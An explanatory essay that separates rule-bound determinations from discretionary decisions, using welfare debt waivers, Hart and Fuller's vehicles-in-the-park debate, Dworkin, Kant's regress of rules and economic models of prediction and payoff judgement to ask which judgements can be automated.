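# Determinations and decisions: which judgements can be automated and which need a responsible person

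## What separates a determination from a decision

A determination is a judgement that follows from a stated rule and the facts, so anyone who applies the rule correctly reaches the same result. A ticket inspector makes one when checking the date on a ticket. A decision is a judgement that the rule and the facts leave open, such as a head teacher's judgement about whether to expel a pupil. Whoever makes a decision chooses between defensible answers and is accountable for the choice.

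Public agencies, banks, insurers and hospitals make huge numbers of both determinations and decisions, and for decades they have been handing parts of this work to computers. The distinction suggests a way to choose which parts. If a rule fixes the answer, it shouldn't matter who or what applies it. Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* says that officials in a bureaucracy, gears in a machine or code in a computer can all operate the same rule with the same outcome. Decisions, on this view, should stay with a person, because a machine cannot be held responsible for a choice. People dispute both claims, and the dispute is hard to follow without a clear idea of how determinations differ from decisions.

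### A claim for a welfare payment

When someone claims a welfare payment, the office has to make three determinations: whether she is old enough, whether she lives in the country, and how much the payment formula gives her. If the age rule is "aged 67 or over" and her birth certificate shows that she is 68, she meets it. Two clerks who disagree about her age cannot both be right, and they can settle the matter by checking the certificate again. Residence may take more work to establish, since she might spend her winters abroad, but if the rule is based on days spent in the country, the clerk can count them. Calculating the payment is arithmetic.

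A year later the office discovers that it has paid her too much. Calculating the overpayment is another determination, because the office runs the formula again with the right figures and subtracts. Whether she has to repay the money is a different kind of question, because many benefit systems let an official waive the debt. In Australia, the Department of Social Services' *6.7.3.40 Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances* allows an official to waive all or part of a debt if the circumstances make recovery inequitable and there are special circumstances "other than financial hardship alone". The parallel guidance for family payments, the Department's *7.3.2.50 Waiver in special circumstances*, describes this as a discretionary provision. Discretion here means authority to weigh the relevant factors and choose between permitted outcomes. Hardship can be one of those factors,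 but if it is the only one, the official should consider writing the debt off instead, which stops recovery without cancelling the debt.

A rule therefore settles part of the waiver question. An official who waives a debt purely because the claimant is poor has made a mistake, much as if he had misread her birth certificate. But no rule settles how severe the hardship must be, or what it must be combined with, before recovery becomes unfair. Law Centre NI's *Amendments to Discretionary Waiver Guidance* (2023) lists the factors that officials in Northern Ireland consider. They include whether the debtor relied on the money to her detriment, whether the department meant her to have it, and whether she can show that she did not benefit from it. The list ends with "any other factor which appears relevant to the decision maker", so nobody can complete it in advance. Two careful officials could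 read the same file and one could waive the debt while the other recovered it, without either having misapplied anything.

A single case usually contains both kinds of judgement. Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian benefits, gives its staff a worked example about Davdar, who had been receiving Youth Allowance. Birth records then showed that Davdar was only 14, too young to qualify. The debt is the full amount, even though Davdar had not knowingly given wrong information. Staff cannot reduce it by the amount of another payment Davdar might have received instead, because they cannot decide entitlement to that payment retrospectively. A short program could take the case this far. The agency then concludes that recovering the money from Davdar would be unfair and unjust, and that special circumstances justify a waiver. This conclusion is a decision, even though nearly everyone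 will agree with it, because no stated rule leads from "aged 14 and honest" to "waive".

Claimants sometimes put the two questions to an agency separately. In the US dispute *Wiles et al v. Commissioner of Social Security*, the family first asked for a formal determination of whether the payment and overpayment amounts were correct. In August 2009, it separately requested a waiver. That request made sense even if the amounts were correct. As the court explained in its ruling, reported as *Wiles v. Colvin*, Congress bars the agency from recovering money from a person who was not at fault if recovery would defeat the purpose of the law or be "against equity and good conscience".

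### Questions that the framework has already decided

*Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991), a talk given to a congress on ethics in Paris, offers an explanation of why someone has to answer for the waiver in a way that nobody has to answer for the birth date. Heinz von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. He asked whether the number 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. It takes less than two seconds to see that it is, and it would take no longer if the number had 7 million digits, because only the last digit counts. Divisibility by 3 is slightly harder to check (the digits add up to 33, so yes). Von Foerster counted Fermat's last theorem and Goldbach's conjecture as decidable too, although nobody had proved either in 1991. Both belong to a framework of logical and mathematical relations in which, he thought, a chain of compelling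 steps must eventually reach a definite yes or no. Mathematicians found the chain for Fermat's theorem within a few years. Whether a question is decidable therefore doesn't depend on how hard it is, and a decidable question can go unanswered for centuries.

Von Foerster contrasted these with questions that are undecidable in principle, and proposed what he called the metaphysical postulate: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." Whoever chose the framework and the rules for getting from question to answer has already settled a decidable question, and the person who works it out only finds the answer. Nothing, not even logic, compels the answer to an undecidable question, so the person who answers it is free and therefore responsible. Von Foerster thought many people find that burden unbearable and have become ingenious at avoiding it. They build hierarchies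 in which everyone can say "I was told to". Politicians announce that they had no choice when they had several. An official who refuses a waiver by claiming that the rules left no alternative, when they did, is avoiding responsibility in the same way.

The postulate also shows that whoever sets the rule makes the choice behind a determination. Parliament chose 67 as the qualifying age and could have chosen 65. That choice settled whether the claimant was old enough before she filled in the form. IAPP's *Automated decision making or automated decision execution*, from an association of privacy professionals, makes the same point about a business that accepts only US payment cards. When its software rejects a foreign card, it is only executing a decision already made. A claimant who thinks the age limit is unjust has a complaint against whoever set it, and the clerk cannot answer that complaint.

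Von Foerster's examples of undecidable questions are weaker than the postulate. He cites the origin of the universe, because nobody was there to watch and people give many different answers. But a question can have a correct answer even if nobody witnessed the event, and some of the answers he mentions, such as a creation 4,000 or 5,000 years ago, are false. He also cites Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that formal systems of logic contain undecidable propositions. Those are precise statements that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute, and they have little to do with a welfare debt. His example of the murderer fits better. Von Foerster holds that nobody can know whether the man was insane; there is only what you, I and the expert say, and each speaker is responsible for saying it.

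"In principle" is too strong for office work. Whether to grant a waiver can be an open question just because nobody has written a rule for it, though somebody could. The US Social Security Administration (2024) has written one for part of its waiver test. Once staff find that an overpaid person was not at fault, they waive the debt if that person or a family member in the household receives food assistance or one of several other needs-based benefits. For those households, staff check benefit records instead of judging hardship. Whether a judgement counts as a determination or a decision therefore depends on the rules in force, and can change with them.

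### Three properties that can come apart

In the welfare claim, a rule fixes the claimant's age status, a correct answer exists, and nobody expects the clerk to defend that answer as a choice. The waiver has no such rule and no single correct answer, and someone has to defend the result. These are three separate properties, and they can occur in various combinations.

A tumour diagnosis has a correct answer but no written rule. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) uses this example in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, a short essay that separates fact-based decisions from judgment-based ones. He treats whether a tumour is cancerous as a question of fact, for which anyone would want the more accurate reader of the test, human or machine. He treats immigration policy as a question of judgment, along with a conflict between one person's right to play music and another's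 right to quiet. He expects people to keep making such value judgments, while machines might apply the resulting rules and "kick the hard cases back to us".

This is a sensible guide to who should do what, but "fact-based" covers two different things. The claimant's age follows from a certificate and a rule that any clerk can apply. The tumour diagnosis is a prediction, an estimate of an unknown fact from data. No doctor can write down a rule that would lead every careful reader of a scan to the same diagnosis. It is still not a decision, because the tumour is either malignant or not, and two opposite answers cannot both be defensible once the biopsy comes back. Clive Robinson, commenting under the essay, objected that Schneier should have written "rule based", because a computer can check whether something falls within simple rules but cannot tell what is factual. That term fits the age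 check but not the diagnosis. Another commenter suggested that once people decide how to aggregate a society's values, even immigration policy probably has an optimal answer. That may be true, but people would still have to decide how to aggregate them, which is von Foerster's point about frameworks again.

James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, drew the contrast more carefully, by whether the standards for judging a decision are clear or fuzzy. When they are clear, every decision turns out correct or incorrect, so it hardly matters if a bettor who routinely picks winning horses can't explain how. Grading essays and choosing a career have fuzzy standards. There is no clear record of right and wrong decisions, so an evaluator has to look at the reasons instead. Moor treated these as two extremes with many cases in between. The Australian waiver is one of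 those cases, because the hardship rule makes some waivers plainly incorrect but leaves the rest open to argument.

A rule can also fix an answer whether or not it matches the facts. When a claimant has no birth records, Services Australia works from an estimated date of birth. If that estimate later changes, staff cannot raise a debt over age for the period before the date of the new determination. Every official who applies the rule will therefore find no debt over age for that period, even if the claimant was too young.

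Responsibility is also separate from the other two properties. In the Wiles dispute, rules and records determined the correct payments, but the agency still had to answer for getting things wrong; the court remarked that one family member had been "troubled more than she should have been by SSA errors". A matter can also be open without anyone having to answer for the result. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, writing in the 1984/85 yearbook of a Berlin research institute, imagined someone holding out a bowl of identical sweets and telling you to take just one. No rule selects a sweet and no sweet is the correct one, but you have nothing to answer for whichever you take. She called this picking, and kept "choosing" for selection with a reason. A decision in the sense defined above needs a reason as well as openness.

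People are often answerable simply because of the position they hold. Moor separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Similarly, a neighbour who knows the benefits claimant well might judge better than the official whether recovering the debt is fair, but only the official can waive it. Showing that a machine judges waivers well would be evidence of its ability, but would not settle whether anyone should give it the power to decide them.

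### Other names for the line

Writers in several fields have drawn similar distinctions, though seldom quite the same one. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, distinguished in 1960 between programmed decisions, which are routine and well defined, and non-programmed ones, which are novel and ill structured. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum insisted in 1976 on "all the difference between deciding and choosing" (quoted in Berry 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). The philosopher Storrs McCall, in *Decision* (online since 2020), distinguished practical decision from cognitive decision, roughly as a judge's job differs from a jury's.

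| Who | Nearer to a determination | Nearer to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Simon (1960) | programmed decision | non-programmed decision |
| Weizenbaum (1976), in *The Limits of Computation* | deciding | choosing |
| Moor (1979) | decision under clear standards | decision under fuzzy standards |
| von Foerster (1991) | decidable question | undecidable question |
| Schneier (November 2025) | fact-based decision | judgment-based decision |
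| IAPP | execution of a decision | the decision itself |
| McCall | cognitive decision | practical decision |

Weizenbaum's row is the most likely to mislead. His "deciding" is something a calculating machine can do, so it is close to determining, and his "choosing" is what this report calls a decision. He also came close to using the word "determination" himself. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum denied that what a computer does should be called "judgment" and called it "a determined calculation, a logical process which could have only one outcome".

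*Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (Bergstra, 2012) uses the closest pair of terms to this report's, but with different meanings. It reserves "decision" for an act by someone in a specified role, with explicit intentions, that produces a recorded outcome for other people to act on, such as signing the contract for a second-hand car. "Action determination" is choosing what to do next, usually in real time, as when a driver sees a light turn red and must choose whether to brake hard, brake gently or drive on. The driver has real options and no time to write anything down. In Bergstra's terms he is determining, though a court might later ask him to justify what he did.

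Legal usage is not a reliable guide either. IAPP points out that on a very rigid reading of European data protection law, a webmail service that rejects a wrong password has made an automated "decision" about the user, even though the outcome was never open. The opposite error occurs in US benefits law. Social Security Administration staff must judge whether an overpaid person was to blame for the overpayment before the agency will consider waiving the debt, and the agency's manual calls the result a "fault determination".

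## When a rule settles the answer

The argument that a rule can settle an answer without anyone's judgement is that a stated rule lists its conditions, and the facts of a case either meet them or do not. If they do, the result follows, and the person who announces it adds nothing. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a lecture given at Windsor, the philosopher John Tasioulas gives the example of a rule that anyone under 18 on polling day is ineligible to vote. A clerk who has the voter's date of birth and the date of the poll can apply this rule without judgement.

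A rule like this can still be hard to apply. Lucy (2023) notes in *Algorithms and adjudication* that tax law may be clear on a point but complicated to apply, because someone has to value assets and work through income, spending, investment and profit. Lucy also credits the legal theorist Neil MacCormick with showing that when the law is clear and nobody contests the facts, a judge could in principle justify the ruling by deduction alone.

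Tasioulas took the voting rule from expert systems, programs that engineers built by writing down what doctors or lawyers know as a series of such rules. The method had some success in chess and routine business administration, but by the late 1980s it had proved too rigid for tasks like translation and recognising objects. So the short argument holds in some cases and fails in others. The problem probably lies in the claim that the facts either meet the conditions or do not. Even if that is always true, someone still has to tell whether they do, and the rule can't settle that.

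### Placing a case under a rule

Immanuel Kant called this ability "judgement" and, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), defined it as the faculty of thinking the particular as contained under the universal. He called judgement determining when a person has the rule and only needs to place the case under it, and reflecting when she has only the case and must find a rule for it. A customs officer who checks the plant in your suitcase against a list of banned plants uses determining judgement, while a botanist with a specimen that matches no known species uses reflecting judgement. The botanist's task is close to Kant's own concerns, which included sorting nature into genera and species as well as judgements of beauty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*.

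Determinations and decisions do not correspond closely to Kant's determining and reflecting judgements. Kant sorts judgements by whether a rule is available at the start, which is a separate question from how far the rule settles the answer. An Australian official deciding whether to waive a debt already has a rule and must judge whether the debtor's situation falls under "special circumstances". In Kant's scheme that is determining judgement, just like checking an age. An official in Northern Ireland comes nearer to reflecting judgement when he reaches the end of his list of factors, where he may consider anything else that seems relevant, and has to work out which features of an unusual case should count.

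Kant's earlier argument about a regress of rules, in the *Analytic of Principles* of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), bears more directly on the claim that rules apply themselves. Suppose you want instructions for telling which cases fall under a rule. Those instructions would be another rule, and to tell whether your case falls under them you would need either judgement or yet another rule, and so on without end. Take a ban on vehicles, where you define a vehicle as a machine for carrying people or goods. Someone may then ask whether a wheeled suitcase is a machine. You can define "machine" too, and each definition may remove some doubts, but at some point a person has to see whether the suitcase fits.

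Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician, judge or ruler may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still apply them badly, either because he lacks the natural gift or because he has not practised enough on examples. In a footnote, Kant called the lack of this gift stupidity and said it had no cure. He called examples the go-cart of judgement, after the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. But he was wary of them, because they seldom match a rule exactly and can lead people to use rules as formulas without understanding them.

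The regress proves that no set of rules, however long, is complete enough to apply itself, but not that applying a rule is uncertain or that two people applying it will reach different answers. Seeing that a woman of 68 is "aged 67 or over" takes judgement in Kant's sense, yet nobody hesitates over it. So the short argument is wrong if it means that no judgement takes place, but it may still be right that nobody has a choice to make, which is all a determination requires.

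The usual reply to the regress is that people don't hesitate because they share a practice. They learn "vehicle" from cars, buses and lorries, and someone who wondered whether a bus was a vehicle would only show that he hadn't learned the word. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued more generally that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they ordinarily count as obeying or breaking the rule. On this view, training and custom stop the regress well before anyone runs out of definitions. That seems right for ordinary cases, but custom covers only cases fairly like the ones people have already met, so the trouble will start with less familiar ones.

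A computer stops the regress in another way. When a program compares two dates, the circuit carries out the instruction without interpreting it. But a person has usually done the placing beforehand. Somebody read the birth certificate and typed in the date, and somebody chose which date the program should treat as the date of birth when the records conflict. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas mentions the philosopher Onora O'Neill's doubt that true algorithms for action are possible, since they would have to include fully determinate instructions for their own enactment. That doubt is close to Kant's regress. The worry is small for birth dates, but it is larger for a benefits form with a box marked "living with a partner". The program will apply its rule to the box perfectly, but nearly all of the difficulty is in deciding whether to tick it.

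### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example of a rule that doesn't settle every case comes from a Harvard lecture by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. Hart thought it plainly forbids a car, but he was less sure about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that people could not use general words to communicate rules unless those words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. These instances make up the rule's settled core. Cases that are like the standard ones in some ways and unlike them in others make up its penumbra.

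Suppose a man wants to drive his family car across the lawn. The park keeper turns him away, as any other keeper would, so this is a determination. A woman then arrives on a bicycle. It has wheels and carries her but has no engine, and English speakers would disagree about whether to call it a vehicle. A keeper who thinks the council wanted quiet will let her in, but one who thinks it wanted to protect pedestrians may not. They agree about the bicycle and the wording, and neither has misread anything, so whichever keeper is on duty makes a decision. If the council adds "including bicycles" to the rule, turning her away becomes a determination.

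Hart wrote that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded". In the penumbra, where a rule's words leave a case in doubt, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether they cover it. Deduction cannot settle this, because a judge can deduce "this may not enter" from "no vehicles" and "this is a vehicle", but the dispute is over whether this is a vehicle.

An ambulance coming for a jogger who has collapsed by the pond raises a different difficulty. It is as clearly a vehicle as a family car is, yet hardly anyone would want the keeper to stop it. If the council's rules exempt emergency services, he can let it through without deciding anything. If they don't, the rule clearly forbids it to enter, and he must either enforce the rule or take it upon himself to make an exception. Making one would be morally right, but he could not justify it by the rule.

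In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller (1958) asked Hart to imagine that some local patriots want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it will be an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, and by the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" it belongs in the core, next to the family car, but it will never move, make a noise or run anybody over. Fuller argued that even the family car is an easy case only because we already have a rough idea of what a park rule is for. A noisy car would defeat the rule's purpose whether the council wanted quiet or safety, so we exclude it without noticing that we have thought about purpose.

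I think his other example is better, because the rule's words cover someone it wasn't meant for and miss someone it was. The rule makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest two men. The first is a passenger who was waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, sitting upright and gently snoring. The second had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down on a bench for the night, but had not yet fallen asleep. If the plain meaning of "sleep" settles the matter, the judge should fine the passenger and release the man with the pillow.

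According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller believed Hart was claiming that the ordinary meaning of individual words fixes the core of a rule. If that was Hart's claim, the truck is a serious counterexample. But the idea of a determination requires only that some cases have a settled answer, whatever settles it. Fuller shows that readers need to know more than the ordinary meaning of a rule's words to apply it, but he doesn't show that they have a choice about the answer. If everyone who applies the park rule knows roughly what it is for and therefore excludes the family car, the exclusion is still a determination.

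The truck is harder, because the answer depends on what the people who run the park expect officials to do when a rule's words and purpose conflict, and the words "no vehicles" don't include that instruction. If keepers are told always to follow the wording, the keeper can turn the truck away as mechanically as he turns away a car, though the result is silly. If they are told to serve the purpose, he has to work out what the purpose is and whether a memorial conflicts with it, so he needs judgement in a case the wording seemed to settle. This is partly why agencies like numbers. "Aged 67 or over" presumably has some purpose to do with people who can no longer be expected to work, but no clerk refuses a pension to a 68-year-old for being fit and wealthy. Clerks leave the purpose to Parliament, and as a result some claimants fall on the wrong side of the number for no good reason.

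### Right answers that take an argument

If Hart was right about the penumbra, judges have to make some new law when a case does not fall clearly under a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* calls this view the discretion thesis. Its most persistent opponent was the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that people had reached it by confusing three senses of the word "discretion", which he separated in his 1967 article *The Model of Rules*.

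Dworkin distinguished three senses of discretion, two of which he called weak. In the first weak sense, a person has discretion because he cannot apply his instructions mechanically. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol may need judgement to decide which five those are, but the order still binds him, and he can get it wrong. In the second, an official has discretion because nobody can overrule him. An umpire's call may be final even though the runner either reached the base before the ball or didn't. Dworkin kept "strong discretion" for a person whose instructions don't cover the choice, like a sergeant told to pick any five men he likes. People can still criticise that sergeant for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but he cannot disobey the order by picking the wrong five.

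The umpire example shows that a decision can be final whether or not the question is open. If a government abolished every appeal against overpayment calculations, the clerk's total would be final, but the clerk would still have no choice about what it was. Judges in the penumbra are very much like the sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men, because they plainly have to use judgement. Dworkin complained that Hart's side had wrongly inferred from this that judges have strong discretion, as though the law gave them no instructions once the rules became unclear.

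Dworkin thought that legal principles still bind judges when the rules give out. One of his favourite cases was *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided by a New York court in 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate in a valid will. Nobody disputed the facts. State law required courts to give effect to valid wills, but it also held that no one may profit from his own wrong. The court refused to let the grandson inherit, over a dissent. If judges make law in such cases, the majority chose the outcome. Dworkin thought instead that the rule about wills and the principle about wrongdoing both bound the judges, who had to work out what the law as a whole already required.

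Dworkin extended this to hard cases generally. Lucy quotes him describing these as cases in which "no settled rule dictates a decision either way" and in which reasonable lawyers disagree. Dworkin held that even these nearly always have a right answer. To find it, a judge asks which set of principles both fits the existing statutes and precedents and puts them in their best moral light, and then asks which side those principles favour. He invented a judge called Hercules, with superhuman skill and unlimited time, to show what it would take to do this properly. Real judges argue roughly in this way. They defend one side as entitled to win, and few say that the law has run out and that they are deciding by their own preferences.

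Dworkin argued that a legal question can have a right answer even if good lawyers who have read everything disagree about it. His reason was that a claim can be true even though nobody can demonstrate it to everyone's satisfaction, and there he was surely correct. Von Foerster relied on something similar when he counted Goldbach's conjecture as decidable before anyone had a proof. A stronger objection to Dworkin is that two sets of principles might fit the law equally well and serve values with no common scale, so that even Hercules would reach a tie. Tasioulas allows for this when he writes that vagueness or incommensurability (the lack of any common measure) can leave a range of outcomes open, such as a range of sentences for one crime. Dworkin thought that true ties would be very rare in a developed legal system, but he did not deny that they were possible, and nobody has a way of counting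 them.

The line between determinations and decisions doesn't depend on who wins this argument. Even if Dworkin is right and *Riggs* had one correct answer, the judges did not necessarily make a determination, because the answer did not follow from a stated rule and the facts. It would have depended on the rule about wills together with a principle about wrongdoing, a view of how much each weighs, and a theory of what makes the whole body of law defensible. A clerk cannot look those up. She would have to argue for them against able people who disagree, and take responsibility for the result.

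Dworkin's theory does change what it means to call such answers "defensible". If there is no right answer, two opposed rulings may be equally good. If Dworkin is right, one of them is a mistake, and it is defensible only in the sense that a competent and honest judge could make a respectable case for it. The difference matters a lot to the losing party, because the court may have denied him something he was entitled to. But the judge is no less responsible for her ruling. She still had to commit herself on a question where no agreed procedure could show her to be right, and in that respect she is worse off than a doctor whose diagnosis a biopsy will confirm or refute.

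### A test by disagreement

An office could test whether a question is a determination or a decision by giving the same file to several competent people who agree on the facts and the rule. They would work separately, then compare their reasoning. If they reach the same answer, or disagree only because someone made a mistake, the question is probably a determination. If they still disagree after checking everything, it is a decision.

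The wording needs care. "The facts" have to be plain facts, such as that the truck runs and that it stands on a pedestal, because describing it as a vehicle in the file already answers the question. "The rule" means the rule as written. Lucy recounts a series of murder cases that occupied the English courts for years, in which everyone accepted that murder requires intention but it was unclear what intention includes. If we said those lawyers did not agree on the rule because they read it differently, we could explain away every disagreement in law. A manager could also dismiss anyone who dissents as not "competent", so she needs to settle who is competent before she sees their answers.

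Disagreement between decision-makers does not by itself show that a rule leaves the answer open. Tasioulas discusses a study of the US asylum system, which allocated applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Random allocation makes it very unlikely that the second judge simply had better cases. Tasioulas distinguishes two possible explanations for such a gap. Some judges may be misapplying the law, or the law may allow a range of outcomes. A third possibility is that the judges disagree about whether to believe the applicants, which is a dispute about facts. Admission rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Someone would have to give several judges the same file, with the facts agreed, and read their reasons.

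The test fails most clearly when people agree for reasons unrelated to the rule, as they would about waiving the debt of Davdar, the 14-year-old on Youth Allowance. So the office should also ask each person to point to the words that produce the answer. They can do this for the age limit, but when asked about Davdar's debt they will talk about fairness, which tells the office that the waiver is still a decision, even though it is an easy one.

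A team that shares a mistake about the rules can take a determination for a decision, or the reverse. If the whole team has forgotten the Australian rule that financial hardship alone cannot justify a waiver, they will argue over whether a claimant with no other difficulty is poor enough, and the question will look open even though the rule settles it. Or they may all believe the rules forbid something that is actually left to their judgement, and their agreement will make a decision look like a determination. Someone from outside the team should catch most of these mistakes.

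The test would not have helped to decide whether a person who makes a careless statement owes anything, in the absence of a contract, to someone who relies on it and loses money. In 1951 a majority of the Court of Appeal answered no in *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co.*, and Lucy writes that lawyers thought the point unproblematic for about a decade. In 1963 the House of Lords answered yes in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*. If judges make law in hard cases, the lawyers of 1955 were right and the law later changed, but if Dworkin was right, most of the profession may have been wrong for years. The test would have shown agreement in 1955 either way. A trial judge at the time would still have been making a determination, because the Court of Appeal's ruling bound him. The test shows whether the rules in force settle a question for the person who has to apply them, and they can do that even when they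 are mistaken or about to change.

Conformity is the failure to worry about most in a large organisation. Officials who share a manager, a training course and a monthly target may treat similar debtors identically even if no rule requires it. A junior who would have waived a debt learns that nobody in the office does, and after a few years she may believe she has no choice. Software can make this worse. Copies of one program always give the same answer, but as Tasioulas observes, an algorithm can be free of random variation and still be persistently wrong. Staff who see the program's answer before forming their own may also move towards it. An office that wants to know whether it has automated a determination should therefore run the test on people who have not seen the program's output, preferably including some who have never worked there.

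## Questions with a correct answer but no written rule

Much of the work that computers now do follows no written rule. Banks use software to spot stolen cards, and hospitals use it to look for tumours on scans. Whether a card is stolen or a scan shows a tumour has a correct answer, but nobody can write down a rule for finding it. For decades computers could not do such work, because a programmer had to spell out every step.

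### Work that nobody could write down

In Herbert Simon's 1960 scheme, a decision is programmed if an organisation has a definite procedure for making it. The procedure need not involve a computer. *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written by Klahr and Leavitt in the mid-1960s, describes how a large manufacturer would have prepared its payroll before computers. The company specified the steps, assigned people to each one and put supervisors over them. A computer could later replace those people fairly easily, because the company had in effect already written the program for its clerks. Scheduling a factory's production was harder to specify in this way. A proposal to expand the plant was so ill-structured that a loose group of executives had to work out how to approach it as they went along.

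Klahr and Leavitt also noticed that work moves between these categories. A new problem often reaches the top of a firm vaguely defined. Executives define it more clearly, and if it recurs they pass it down to a department that turns it into a procedure. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon called the boundary between the two kinds of problem "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization". He had long expected computers to cross it. In 1958 he and Allen Newell announced that computers were about to reach "the exercise of judgment and intuition". Eight years later Klahr and Leavitt, who quoted that forecast, found that computers had taken over many routine jobs but had hardly touched those of top managers.

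Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built a theory of the labour market on the same contrast. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their example was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards and needed more than 10,000 of them for one silk portrait of Jacquard. They thought that a modern computer, though vastly faster, still needed instructions for every contingency. They therefore classed watching the temperature of a steel finishing line as routine, but not driving through city traffic or reading the handwriting on a cheque, although most adults do the last two without much effort.

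The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, an experienced driver cannot state the rules she follows, so no programmer can write them into code.

The American data fitted this account quite well. Autor and colleagues combined official job descriptions with census and survey records from 1960 to 1998, and ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved. On a scale where the 1960 average was the 50th percentile, non-routine interactive work such as managing and persuading had reached the 62nd by 1998. Routine cognitive work such as record-keeping rose slightly and then fell to the 44th. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest, and small in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. This is what one would expect if computers were replacing people wherever someone could write the instructions, though the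 economists acknowledged that it was not an experiment.

Autor and colleagues' distinction between routine and non-routine tasks differs from the one between determinations and decisions. Their table of examples puts medical diagnosis in the same cell as managing people, because in 2003 nobody could write adequate instructions for either. But a diagnosis is right or wrong, whereas two good managers might promote different people and both have a defensible case. Even a determination can include a non-routine step, such as reading a birth date from a handwritten certificate before applying the age rule. These differences mattered little in practice while computers could follow only written instructions. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology that had so far played little part.

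### Learning from examples

Machine learning largely removed the need for someone to state the rule. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the example of recognising faces, which people do easily but would struggle to explain. Instead of writing a rule, a programmer can give a computer a large collection of photographs labelled with the right names, and the computer adjusts its formula until it can match new photographs to names. The economists call this prediction, even when the missing fact is not about the future, such as the name of the person in a picture.

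Polanyi's driver still can't say what she knows, but that matters much less if somebody can tell whether an answer is right. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, although Autor and colleagues' 2003 table also listed truck driving as a non-routine task with little scope for computers.

A diagnosis made by a trained program is still not a determination, even though the program contains a formula and every copy gives the same answer to the same scan. A pension age of 67 makes it true that a woman of 66 does not qualify, but the program's formula does not make a tumour malignant or benign.

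### What each outcome is worth

Someone who has a prediction still has to choose what to do. In the usual economic model of choice, a person picks an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, *θ*. Each combination of action and state has a payoff, *u*(*x*, *θ*), and she picks the action with the highest average payoff, given how likely she thinks each state is. A prediction improves her estimate of *θ*, but the model assumes that she already knows *u*. Agrawal and colleagues asked how she learns *u*, and used "judgment" to mean working out what each action is worth in each state. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use the more specific term "payoff judgment".

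In the 2018 model, perfect prediction has no value if nobody has worked out the payoffs. Suppose a surgeon values leaving any growth alone at 5. Operating is worth either 10 or −10, and she thinks the two are equally likely for each kind of growth. Operating is therefore worth 0 on average, so she leaves every growth alone. If a scanner identifies the kind exactly, she still doesn't know whether operating on that kind is worth 10 or −10, so she still leaves it alone. If she then works out the payoff, she will operate in the half of cases where it is 10 and leave the growth alone in the rest. Her average rises from 5 to 7.5, minus any loss from delay.

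The economists assume that only people can do this work and that it is "not a prediction problem". That seems right for only part of it. Whether operating on a certain growth lengthens patients' lives is a question of fact that a hospital with good records could predict, but it couldn't learn from any records whether a shorter life without pain is better than a longer one with it. The 2025 model further blurs the line between fact and value, because in it a doctor's payoff judgment is her ability to find a treatment for the condition she has diagnosed, and much of that is medical knowledge.

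The same mixture of fact and value turns up when a benefits agency screens claims for fraud. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *L* the loss from paying a false claim, and *H* the harm of stopping an honest one. Assume for simplicity that paying an honest claim and stopping a false one cost nothing. Then paying costs *pL* on average and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*H*, so the agency should stop the payment when

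*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, the predicted probability above which the agency acts. If *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 0.8 when *H* is 4,000 and 0.5 when *H* is 1,000.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives each of 1,000 claims a 0.7 probability of being false, so that 700 are false and 300 are honest. Paying them all loses 700,000. Stopping them all does 1.2 million of harm if *H* is 4,000, but only 300,000 if *H* is 1,000. The agency should therefore pay in the first case and stop in the second, although the predictions are the same. A better predictor would help to separate the honest claims from the false ones, but it would not give the value of *H*.

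An agency that sets a threshold *t* also chooses a value for *H*, even if it never discusses *H*, because the threshold makes sense only if *H* equals *L* × *t* / (1 − *t*).

| Threshold | Value of *H* it implies when *L* is 1,000 | What happens to a claim with *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | stopped |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | stopped |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | paid |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | paid |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | paid |

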